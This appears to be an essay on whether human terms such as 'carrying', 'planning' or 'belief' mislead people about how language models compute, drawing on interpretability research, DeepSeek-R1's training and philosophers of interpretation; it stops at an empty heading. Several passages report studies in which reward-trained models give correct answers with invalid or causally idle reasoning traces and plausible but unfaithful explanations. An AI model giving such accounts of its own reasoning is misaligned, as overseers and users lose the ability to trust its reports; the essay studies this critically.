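# Do human categories distort our understanding of what AI systems compute?

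## What it means to read a computation in human terms

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. They underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as software agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People who use or study these systems mostly describe them in words developed for describing humans. They say, for example, that a model "realised" its mistake, "planned" ahead, "wanted" to pass the test or "carried the one". Each of these is a human frame, a category or pattern of explanation taken from how people understand one another. Frames bring expectations, so we expect someone who carries the one when adding 47 and 38 to manage 127 and 48 too. Whether a model's computation meets such expectations is an empirical question, separate from whether any model is conscious. Some philosophers suspect that the familiar words often do harm through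 domestication, making an unfamiliar process seem understood while leaving out or replacing what is different about it.

Interpreting an AI system always involves some translation into human terms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as explaining what the system does in terms a human can understand. He expects belief and desire, or close relatives of them, to be central to such explanations, because a list of active concepts doesn't show how the system combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them. But he grants that belief and desire are crude terms that may need refining before they explain much about AI. It remains unclear which human terms are accurate for which systems, and how to test this.

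### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's basic training task is to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. The weights then stay fixed when someone enters a prompt. The program turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass and yields one token.

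A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* describes, has 32 layers, each of which passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. That makes about 131,000 activations per token, not counting those computed inside each layer, and none of them is labeled. Researchers search them for patterns that seem to stand for something, such as Paris or a cat, and call these patterns features. The model's process is the whole series of causal steps, through all these numbers, that turns input into output.

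### Reasoning traces and the training behind them

A transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits the work it can do in one forward pass. It can do more by writing out intermediate results, because each token it generates becomes input to the next pass. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that intermediate text lets a transformer of fixed depth solve problems that it otherwise could not. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simple task in which the model receives a set of arrows that form two separate chains, plus a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. The paper shows that the model cannot find the answer in a single step but can easily find it by following the arrows one at a time.

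The text that a model generates before its final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers use reinforcement learning to encourage this text. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, but did not score the content of the reasoning. For maths problems in the training data, an answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, according to the team's longer account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

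During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The team called this an "aha moment", a phrase taken from a trace where it interrupts an equation. The phrase interprets the change as sudden insight, a human category. The reward alone supports only a weaker claim, that this sort of text either helped produce correct answers or appeared alongside text that did.

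Some of the human voice in such traces comes from the text the models were trained on. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore had people rewrite traces in a natural conversational style, used the results as examples for a language model to rewrite more, and had people check the output. A reward for staying in one language made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero's traces tended to use "we" or no pronoun, while R1's more often use "I". *DeepSeek-R1* gives user experience as the motive, says the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and attributes the vivid patterns mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The rewriting doesn't explain R1-Zero's "aha moment", which came before it. But R1-Zero's base model had learned from a good deal of worked mathematics and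 from web pages, some of them full of answers from OpenAI's models, so there were plenty of precedents for the phrasing.

Rewarding a model for correct answers favours traces that help it reach them, whether or not those traces are sound derivations. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems in which a program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right inputs and arithmetic. The training examples contained only valid traces, but on the hardest problems, which were harder than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The researchers conclude that a correct answer is poor evidence that the trace is valid, though an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful work internally.

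### What people interpret, and how they can check

People interpret a model's behaviour, traces, self-explanations and internal features. Behaviour, meaning what a model outputs across many inputs, is the most accessible. A self-explanation is the model's reply when someone asks how it reached an answer. The model generates this reply in new forward passes, and nothing in that process guarantees access to the passes that produced the answer. Behaviour, traces and self-explanations usually reach the reader as ordinary language, so it is natural to read them as one would read a person. Internal features are numbers, and researchers bring in human terms when they name a pattern in them.

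Researchers cannot tell by reading alone whether a reading fits the process, so they change an input, a trace or an activation and see what changes downstream. Changing an input can be as simple as swapping one number in a word problem. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested traces by cutting the text off after each token and forcing the model to answer immediately. If the eventual answer is already about as probable after a few tokens as after the full trace, the rest of the trace did little to decide it. The team measured how much the answer depended on the trace before and after reinforcement learning on final answers. In a model with three billion weights, this dependence fell on 19 of 40 tasks, even though training improved accuracy overall. On many of those tasks, the model could learn to answer just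 as well with no trace. These were small models, and a little prior training on good example traces largely fixed the problem, so the result is better evidence about what outcome rewards guarantee than about the largest reasoning models.

A finer test removes one sentence from a model's reasoning text, keeps the rest, and has the model regenerate a later sentence. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) uses this test to compare the model's process with the narrative, meaning the steps and dependencies a human reader thinks the text shows. Researchers can also intervene inside the network with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see how the output changes.

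### Two programs that add

Suppose one program adds the way schoolchildren do. Given 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A second program stores the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 in a table. It finds row 47 and column 38 and prints the entry, which is also 85.

A program that adds by carrying and one that looks up sums in a table give the same answers for all numbers below 100. An observer who has watched either one might say "it carries" and would predict that it can also add 127 and 48. The first program prints 175, but the second fails because its table has no row for 127. The programs also respond differently to internal changes. Disabling the carry from the units to the tens in the first program makes 4,500 of the 10,000 sums ten too small, those whose last digits add up to ten or more.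 The table has no such step, and corrupting its entry for 47 and 38 makes only that sum wrong.

A description of a computation can be true at one level and false at another. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed in 1982 that information-processing systems need description at several levels, and Ku and colleagues apply his scheme to language models. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves, here addition. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, here carrying or looking up. The implementation level concerns the physical form, which might be a laptop's chip or the gears of an old cash register. "It adds" is true of both programs for numbers up to 99, and both could run on the same laptop, but "it carries" is true of only one. People go wrong when they establish what a system computes and then assume, without further evidence,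 how it does so. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that researchers can now study how trained networks compute by interpreting their representations and the algorithms that operate on them.

The example suggests a general test for human frames. A frame distorts when it leads to wrong predictions about what happens if someone changes the inputs, the trace or the internals, or when it hides a difference that matters for such predictions. "It carries" leads to a wrong prediction about the table. "It knows its sums" leads to no wrong predictions below 100 for either program, but it hides the difference one needs to know to predict what happens at 127. A frame does not fail the test just because it comes from people, since "it carries" comes from primary school and is correct about the first program. Whether a frame distorts also depends on which changes matter to the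 person using it. The difference between the programs doesn't matter to someone who will never enter a number above 99 or repair the program.

A frame can also be half right. Most computers add in binary, and a binary adder does carry, but it doesn't carry tens as we do in school arithmetic. Testing it on inputs such as 127 + 48 can't expose this difference, because both methods give the correct sum. The difference shows only when we change the internals. If we disable the carry out of the adder's lowest place, the answer is too low by two whenever both numbers are odd, whereas the school method predicts a shortfall of ten.

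Real models have failed in a comparable way. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. We would expect this gap from a model trained to predict text, because 30 appears in text more often than 29. Describing the model as counting would give us no reason to expect it.

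Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still process information differently. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) retells his best-known illustration as a robot that imitates a person called Val by looking up how Val would respond to any sounds it detects. The robot could pass some psychological tests without any of the processes that the tests are meant to detect. This seems right in principle, but in practice a lookup table covers only a limited range of inputs. A table for multiplication up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes, and an unlimited range would take an infinitely long table. Tests on well-chosen new inputs therefore remain good evidence about how a system produces its answers, although they cannot rule out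 every rival explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose both programs print the explanation "7 plus 8 is 15, write 5, carry the 1" along with the answer. This explanation is faithful for the first program because it matches the process the program used. For the second it is merely plausible, meaning that it convinces readers but doesn't match the process. Readers can't tell which explanation is faithful from the text alone, because the wording is identical.

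In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) and how accurately it describes the model's reasoning (faithfulness). They did so because researchers often conflated the two. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), readers compare an explanation's steps with what they already think correct steps look like. For example, anyone who learned to carry at school will find carrying a plausible step in addition.

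An explanation can be useful without accurately describing how a model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words to explain its decisions, but picks random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, even though none of them shows how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation as a true account of how the model reached it. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

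Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The adding programs violate that assumption below 100, where they give the same answers by different processes. Most explanations cannot be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and the region of inputs. For example, a third adding program could use the table below 100 and carry above it. "Carry the 1" would then describe how the program computes 127 + 48 but not how it computes 47 + 38.

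## Philosophical arguments about understanding a mind unlike one's own

Long before language models, philosophers argued about how to understand unfamiliar minds, including those of other people, animals, speakers of unknown languages and the writers of old texts. Most accept that interpreters have to start from their own categories, but they disagree about what, if anything, can correct those categories afterwards.

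### What an interpreter brings along

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that a reader's preconceptions make understanding possible. His book *Truth and Method* (1960) is about hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. He calls these preconceptions "prejudices", in an older, neutral sense of the word: judgements that someone makes before examining everything relevant. From the first page, a reader guesses what the whole text is about and reads each sentence in light of that guess. When sentences don't fit, she revises the guess and reads the following sentences differently. Gadamer thinks that a reader without expectations would be no more objective, because she would have nothing to revise.

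Suppose a modern reader finds a medieval English poet calling a saint "sely", which she recognises as an old form of "silly". She first takes it for mockery, but the rest of the poem is reverent, so she consults a dictionary and learns that the word then meant blessed or innocent. She has reason to look the word up only because she assumes that the poem makes sense as a whole and is probably right about its subject. Gadamer calls this assumption the "fore-conception of completeness".

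This account works well for poems, because the meaning the reader wants is in the text and its language. A model's process isn't in the text, so a reader who believes the table program's description of carrying will find nothing in the wording to make her doubt it. Developers can also remove the oddities that might have made her hesitate, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's traces.

In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas accuses most Western philosophy of reducing the other to the same. On his account, to comprehend something is to bring it under a general concept one already has, and then to deal with it as an instance of that concept. For Levinas, another person always exceeds my idea of him. I meet him as other when he speaks to me and makes demands on me, and no classification can replace that. The charge is ethical and concerns human beings, so it doesn't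 imply that we owe a language model anything, but the part about knowledge does apply to models. A concept can seem to fit a model because whoever applied it dropped what did not fit, much as happens in domestication.

Jacques Derrida objected in *Violence and Metaphysics* (1964) that I can recognise another person as a person only if I first take him to be an "I" like me. Levinas also gives us a reason to suspect that a description has left something out, but no way in practice to find out which of two descriptions of a machine has left out more. If every concept reduces what it covers, then "it carries" and "it looks the sum up" are equally at fault, yet only the first leads to false predictions about the table program.

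Some interpreters try to do without concepts and imagine themselves in the other's place. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, describes a limit to this in an argument about consciousness. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their calls, a sense humans lack. A person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but this shows only what it would be like for that person to behave like a bat. Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat, but people have only human experience to draw on when they try to imagine it.

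Nagel's argument allows that we can know something about a bat's experience, as he made clear in a reply to Ristau. She had described how much researchers had learned about the experiences of bats and other animals since Nagel's original paper. Nagel said such results were precisely what he had in mind when he proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience that would not depend on imagining it.

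A bat's information processing is easier to study than its experience. The echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns after about a hundredth of a second, and a zoologist can investigate how the bat's brain uses that delay without imagining being a bat. Nagel's argument therefore doesn't limit the study of how a system works, but it does give a reason against imagining oneself in the system's place. A person who imagines counting the letters in a list will expect 29 letters to be about as easy as 30, but GPT-4 did much worse with 29.

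### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when people agree. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but her translation of their word for "same" would rest on similar guesses. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

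The linguist writes "rabbit" because her own language divides things up that way. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) quotes Quine as saying that when we translate, "we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own". If so, every translation imposes some of the translator's categories, but this need not distort what the speakers mean in any way that a test could reveal. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" lead to the same predictions about what the speakers will say. Similarly, researchers may be unable to show that a pattern of activations stands for rabbits and not for their undetached parts, but they lose no predictions by calling it a rabbit feature. The name is misleading if the pattern also responds to hutches and carrots, which researchers can check.

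Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's approach, illustrates it with a companion who sees a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged the boat, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't tell which from the remark alone, because what someone says depends both on what he believes and on what his words mean.

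An interpreter who knows neither a speaker's beliefs nor what his words mean cannot begin to interpret him. Davidson's solution is for her to assume that the speaker is right about most things. She finds out which sentences he accepts as true and assigns each one the truth conditions that she believes hold when he accepts it. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson regards it as "a condition of having a workable theory".

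Charity therefore presupposes agreement, as Davidson makes clear. The interpreter has to begin by assuming it, and she can't make mistakes until she has matched the speaker's sentences with her own. So she can't report the general agreement as a discovery, just as someone who zeroes a kitchen scale with a pan on it can't report that the pan weighs nothing. She can still discover errors, because some of the speaker's sentences will be false under even the best translation, and she can ask whether he had a poor view or some other excuse. Her translation may also fail on sentences she did not use to build it. If every new sentence needs a new excuse, either the translation is wrong or there was no meaning to translate.

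Charity is too easy to apply to language models. They learn largely from sentences that people wrote, many of them in the interpreter's own community, so much of their output will agree with her beliefs whatever process produces it. It is also unclear which sentences a model accepts as true, since it may assert something in reply to one prompt and deny it in another. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. Where the output is stable, charity settles at most what it means. An interpreter using it would credit both adding programs with the belief that 47 plus 38 is 85, but would not learn whether either program carries.

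In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a reply to Davidson, David Lewis imagines getting to know a man called Karl. We know nothing in particular about Karl's beliefs, desires or meanings, but we know everything we could use about him as a physical system. The task, in a passage Chalmers quotes, is to start from these facts and "solve for the rest". Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, as Chalmers points out, while Lewis's may also look inside Karl's head.

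Lewis also gives charity a different form, in which we should take Karl to believe and desire what we would in his place, given the life he has had. Karl can therefore be wrong about a great deal if his evidence was misleading. A further principle requires that his beliefs and desires make sense of what his body does. If his arm goes up, we should find that he wanted something he believed raising it would bring about.

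This version still presupposes agreement, but now about how to draw conclusions from evidence and what is basically worth wanting. Such agreement is harder to assume for a language model than for Karl. Nobody knows what we would believe in the place of a system whose history consists of predicting tokens and earning rewards, and trying to imagine it raises the problem Nagel found with imagining being a bat. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later called his formulation "unduly individualistic", because Karl is not a unique being and facts about others of his kind matter too. It isn't obvious what a model's kind would be. If it is other language models, we may count some odd behaviour as normal that we would consider a malfunction if we compared the model with the people whose writing it learned from.

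### Whether a mind could be untranslatable

So far, every interpreter has assumed that a translation exists. Some writers have supposed that other people, or other beings, think in a conceptual scheme so different from ours that their beliefs have no counterpart in our terms. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson argues that we can't make sense of the idea of such different schemes. He identifies a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into one another, so schemes differ only where translation fails. He also notes that the usual examples undermine the claim they are meant to support. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, explained the content of Hopi sentences in English to show how alien Hopi metaphysics was.

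To say that translation had failed completely, we would need some reason to call an activity a language even though we could translate none of it. Davidson considers two possible reasons. The first is that the activity organises the world, or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if we could tell which things a language arranges, we would share enough with its speakers to begin translating. The second is that the activity fits the evidence. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien conceptual scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable.

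Davidson then asks what "true" could mean for a language that we cannot translate. He uses the logician Alfred Tarski's condition that a theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other German sentence. The part after "if and only if" translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we cannot understand truth without translation, so the definition of an alien scheme is empty.

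Partial failures of translation are easier to understand, because we can use the sentences that do translate to see where the others fail. But then we don't have to conclude that the speakers have a different concept, since they may just have a different opinion, as with the yawl. Davidson says that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of everyone sharing one either.

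The argument's weak point is the step from translation to truth. Tarski's condition concerns theories of truth that we state in our own language, so it doesn't obviously rule out a system that gets things right in terms we can't grasp. Nagel made this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to infer that there was nothing to understand.

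Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have contents that we lack, where a content is what an output or a state means. They imagine a community in which lifespans are falling and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and much else, and reports a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system, and no word or phrase of ours covers them all. Their stranger example is a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. It stops using ordinary geometry, combines spatial and political relations, and produces maps that nobody can read as maps. Even when a system prints an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", it may be using our words for contents of its own.

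Cappelen and Dever think radical translation can fail to produce a result in two ways. We might see that a system is sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Or we might be unable to begin translating, because the method requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, and the AI systems we know have nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs.

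Davidson could accept the data-mining case, because he grants that one language may have a predicate that no predicate in another matches, provided that both languages pick out the same objects. Here we can recognise the patients, the birds and the weather. The map-maker is the real challenge to him, but we need a reason to think that its products mean anything. Cappelen and Dever address this problem by imagining Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects, Alex replies that rocks come to mean things in their own way, through the position of their quartz crystals. This reply is unconvincing because the position of crystals is the wrong sort of fact to give anything a meaning.

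Metasemantics is the study of which facts give words and states their meanings. On one theory, a name such as "Aristotle" refers to a man because our use of it traces back to him through a causal chain of earlier uses. Cappelen and Dever argue that it is contingent which facts fix our meanings. Different facts would fix them if we ignored the history of names and never deferred to experts, and different facts again may fix what an AI system means. They raise the possibility that what GPT-3, an early language model, means by "snow is white" depends on how Common Crawl, a web archive used in its training, extracts text from websites.

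They distinguish such a proposal from the pet rock by asking what contents are for, which they compare to asking what a recession is. A barter economy without banks or jobs could still have a recession if changes in bartering amounted to a slowdown in growth, but a general need for haircuts could never be one. Likewise, unfamiliar facts about a system can determine its contents if those contents help to explain and assess what the system does.

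Davidson thus ties meaning to translation, while Cappelen and Dever tie it to the role that contents play. Role is more practical to study in software, because researchers can change an internal pattern and record the effects before anyone can say what the pattern stands for. But Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien contents are possible. They give no example of an actual system whose contents interpreters tried and failed to understand, and they describe classifiers that recognise ducks or tumours as fundamentally different from us but not alien.

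They also claim that we could communicate with a system whose contents we lack, at least in a looser sense they call "communication*". One way is bridging, in which we find a content of ours that plays a corresponding role. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so neither translates the other, but someone who takes one for the other will usually understand well enough. The other way is integration, in which we adopt the system's content. We can stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes", but this only identifies the feature by its connection to the system. For "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, we would have to stand in the right relation to the system, and finding out which relation is right requires the alien metasemantics we were trying to understand.

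Bridging looks more achievable, and it supports their claim as long as communication doesn't require identical contents. But bridging usually leaves something out, and if the interpreter doesn't say what was omitted, the content will seem more familiar than it is.

### Predictive patterns and generalised attitudes

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set a more modest standard for interpretation. According to *The Intentional Stance* (1987), we can treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and see whether this predicts its behaviour. This method often works for chess programs. Someone who knows nothing about a program's code can predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

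In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains why he considers such beliefs real. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, shifted one square diagonally. The rules cover only individual cells, but anyone who sees a glider in open space can predict, without computing any cells, that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps. Dennett considers the glider a real pattern because predicting with it takes much less computation and still works well, and he thinks beliefs are real in the same way.

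This answers the claim that human categories always distort what they describe. A category is right to the extent that it picks out a real pattern and lets us predict. It can also be right only within limits. The glider description fails once the glider hits something, and we then have to return to describing the individual cells. Similarly, "GPT-4 counts" predicts well when there are 30 letters to count but badly when there are 29, so "GPT-4 favours numbers that are common in text" picks out a better pattern.

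But the standard depends on which predictions we ask for. Dennett's stance predicts behaviour, so we can't use it to distinguish the two adding programs below 100. To tell them apart there, we also need predictions about internal changes. Chalmers groups Dennett with Quine and Davidson as philosophers who interpret from behaviour, and thinks approaches like Lewis's, which allow internal evidence, have gradually replaced theirs.

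Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was no "real-life task", since nobody knows all the relevant physical facts about a person. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI, because researchers can know a network's weights, activations, inputs and outputs almost completely. He wants to use these facts to work out the system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, desiring or supposing that something is the case. He focuses first on these attitudes because people use them to predict one another.

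Chalmers thinks a list of a system's active concepts is not enough. It doesn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", and it leaves out the system's attitude. For example, the representation that banks often deny loans to members of a certain group may be accurate if it is a belief, but it is discriminatory if it is a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

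Philosophical theories of mental content suggest two ways to get from activations to such entries. A pattern may represent cats because it carries information about them, becoming active when the input concerns cats. Or it may represent them because of how the system uses it, so that strengthening the pattern makes the system talk about cats. The information-based approach works better for perception, while the use-based approach works better for abstract concepts. Chalmers considers both.

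One experiment shows that the concept of "belief" fits a language model only in part. Meng and colleagues (2022) found that a middle layer in the model GPT-J was crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can adjust this layer so that the model answers "Rome". The change spreads to related outputs, and the model will advise people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, as it would if it had acquired a false belief. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, whereas a person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions.

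Chalmers wants room to refine categories such as belief and desire. Patricia and Paul Churchland, philosophers who want to replace everyday psychology with something more scientific, have long criticised these categories as crude. Chalmers proposes generalised propositional attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind, and whose objects need not have the structure of a sentence. A mouse's map-like representation of places would count, as would the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Some contents may have no expression in any human language, and a thought log would need new notation for these.

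He also grants that the psychological principles that hold for people may fail for AI systems. But he expects AI systems to follow at least some version of the principle that a system does what it believes will bring about what it desires, because that is plausibly part of what desiring is.

A generalised attitude implies less about a system than an ordinary one does. If a thermostat can have a goal, then learning that a model has a goal gives us no reason to expect it to resent obstacles or be pleased when it succeeds. Chalmers's categories avoid making an unfamiliar mind seem familiar only for readers who drop such expectations, which is hard to do while still using the word "goal".

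### Text without a human life behind it

Some philosophers apply hermeneutics to language models because the models learned from human writing. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) starts from a distinction between explanation and understanding associated with the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. We explain a castle by describing the materials and techniques its builders used. To understand it, we have to know why they wanted a castle in that place at that time, which requires history.

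Demichelis thinks AI requires understanding as well. Existing techniques can estimate how much each variable contributed to a result, but to see why a model's results are biased, we also have to consider the history and society that produced them. He quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's remark that even when algorithms produce nonsense, the nonsense tends to be structured vaguely like historical prejudices.

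Gadamer's theory lends this some support. He held that a text's meaning always goes beyond what its author had in mind, so a reader can interpret it without settling whether anyone meant it. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, explain how a model's text can have a meaning to interpret. The way people use words leaves statistical patterns in their writing, and these patterns reflect some of what the words mean. A program that models the patterns also models part of the meaning, though in a limited and distorted way, since writing captures only some of what people do with language.

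Durt and colleagues' own example also shows how a charitable reading can go wrong. They gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked whether people had had strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3's reply described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and included the statement that it had never experienced anything like them before. A charitable reader would treat this as testimony, but GPT-3 cannot catch Covid. Durt and colleagues point out that readers fill in the context that a text lacks. In the *Introduction* to a journal issue on language models, Durt and Krämer report Durt's distinction between "co-text" and context. Models transform co-text, the numerical relations between parts of a text, while context also includes the situation and lived experience that give language its meaning for people.

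Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, argues that written language works in two ways. People interpret it, and machines calculate with statistical relations among its tokens. She doesn't consider it a defect that machines calculate without regard to meaning, because people learn to do something similar. Someone with written tables for adding and multiplying single digits can do long arithmetic, including carrying the one, by producing the right marks in the right order without thinking about numbers. A description of a person can therefore also be wrong if it assumes that anyone who carries correctly understands why carrying works.

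Philosophers who reject human-like descriptions of AI still disagree about whether a language model has a world of its own. Durt and Krämer summarise an exchange on this between M. Beatrice Fazi and Shane Denson. Fazi holds that a language model builds an internal representational world by uniting representations into a coherent structure, and that this requires no self. Denson, drawing on Davidson's attack on conceptual schemes, denies that chatbots produce closed-off worlds, because people and machines share the world in which they communicate. If Denson is right, people trying to understand a model have common ground with it from the start, whereas on Fazi's view they may have to reconstruct an internal order that differs from theirs.

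Hermeneutics works better for interpreting a model's text than for explaining the process that produced it. A recipe from a language model means what the same words would mean in a cookbook, and a cook who misreads it can correct herself as Gadamer described. Knowing that the training text came from humans can also suggest hypotheses about the process, as it does for GPT-4's trouble with 29, but rereading the output cannot test them. The reader who saw mockery in the word "sely" could discover her mistake because the rest of the poem was reverent, but someone who misunderstands a model's process may find that the rest of the text is consistent with her mistake.

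## Behavioural tests and the two opposite biases

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when to describe animal behaviour in human terms. Animals can't explain what they do, so researchers infer their abilities from tests of their behaviour. Language models do produce explanations, but these may not match how the models reached their answers, so researchers often use behavioural tests for them too.

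### The dispute over animal minds

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. People who questioned Hans leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof and, without realising it, raised their heads when he reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move. "He calculates" was a bad description of Hans because it would lead people to expect, wrongly, that he could answer questions when the questioner couldn't.

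The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a safeguard against such mistakes in 1894. Under his rule, now called Morgan's canon, psychologists should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan had watched his terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony pushed his head through the railings in one place after another until he lifted the latch by accident, and he took weeks to become good at it. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have concluded that he understood latches.

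The canon protects only against giving animals too much credit. In the 1990s, the Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, ruling out in advance that animals share traits with us. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar situations, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour, because the species share ancestors. This argument is weaker for language models than for chimpanzees, because models don't share our ancestry. They do learn from our writing, but very different processes can produce the same text.

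The philosopher Cameron Buckner named a related bias "anthropofabulation". *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) explains that it combines human-centred definitions of psychological terms with an exaggerated picture of what humans can do. For instance, a critic might deny that a chimpanzee understands what a rival can see on the grounds that it merely follows the rival's gaze, although people often do the same.

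Millière and Rathkopf side with the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote of this debate that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Sober thinks denying an animal an ability it has is as much a mistake as crediting it with one it lacks, so neither should be the default. Pfungst's work is a good model because he found conditions in which arithmetic and cues predicted different results, so he could choose between the two explanations without Morgan's canon.

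### Human words in research papers

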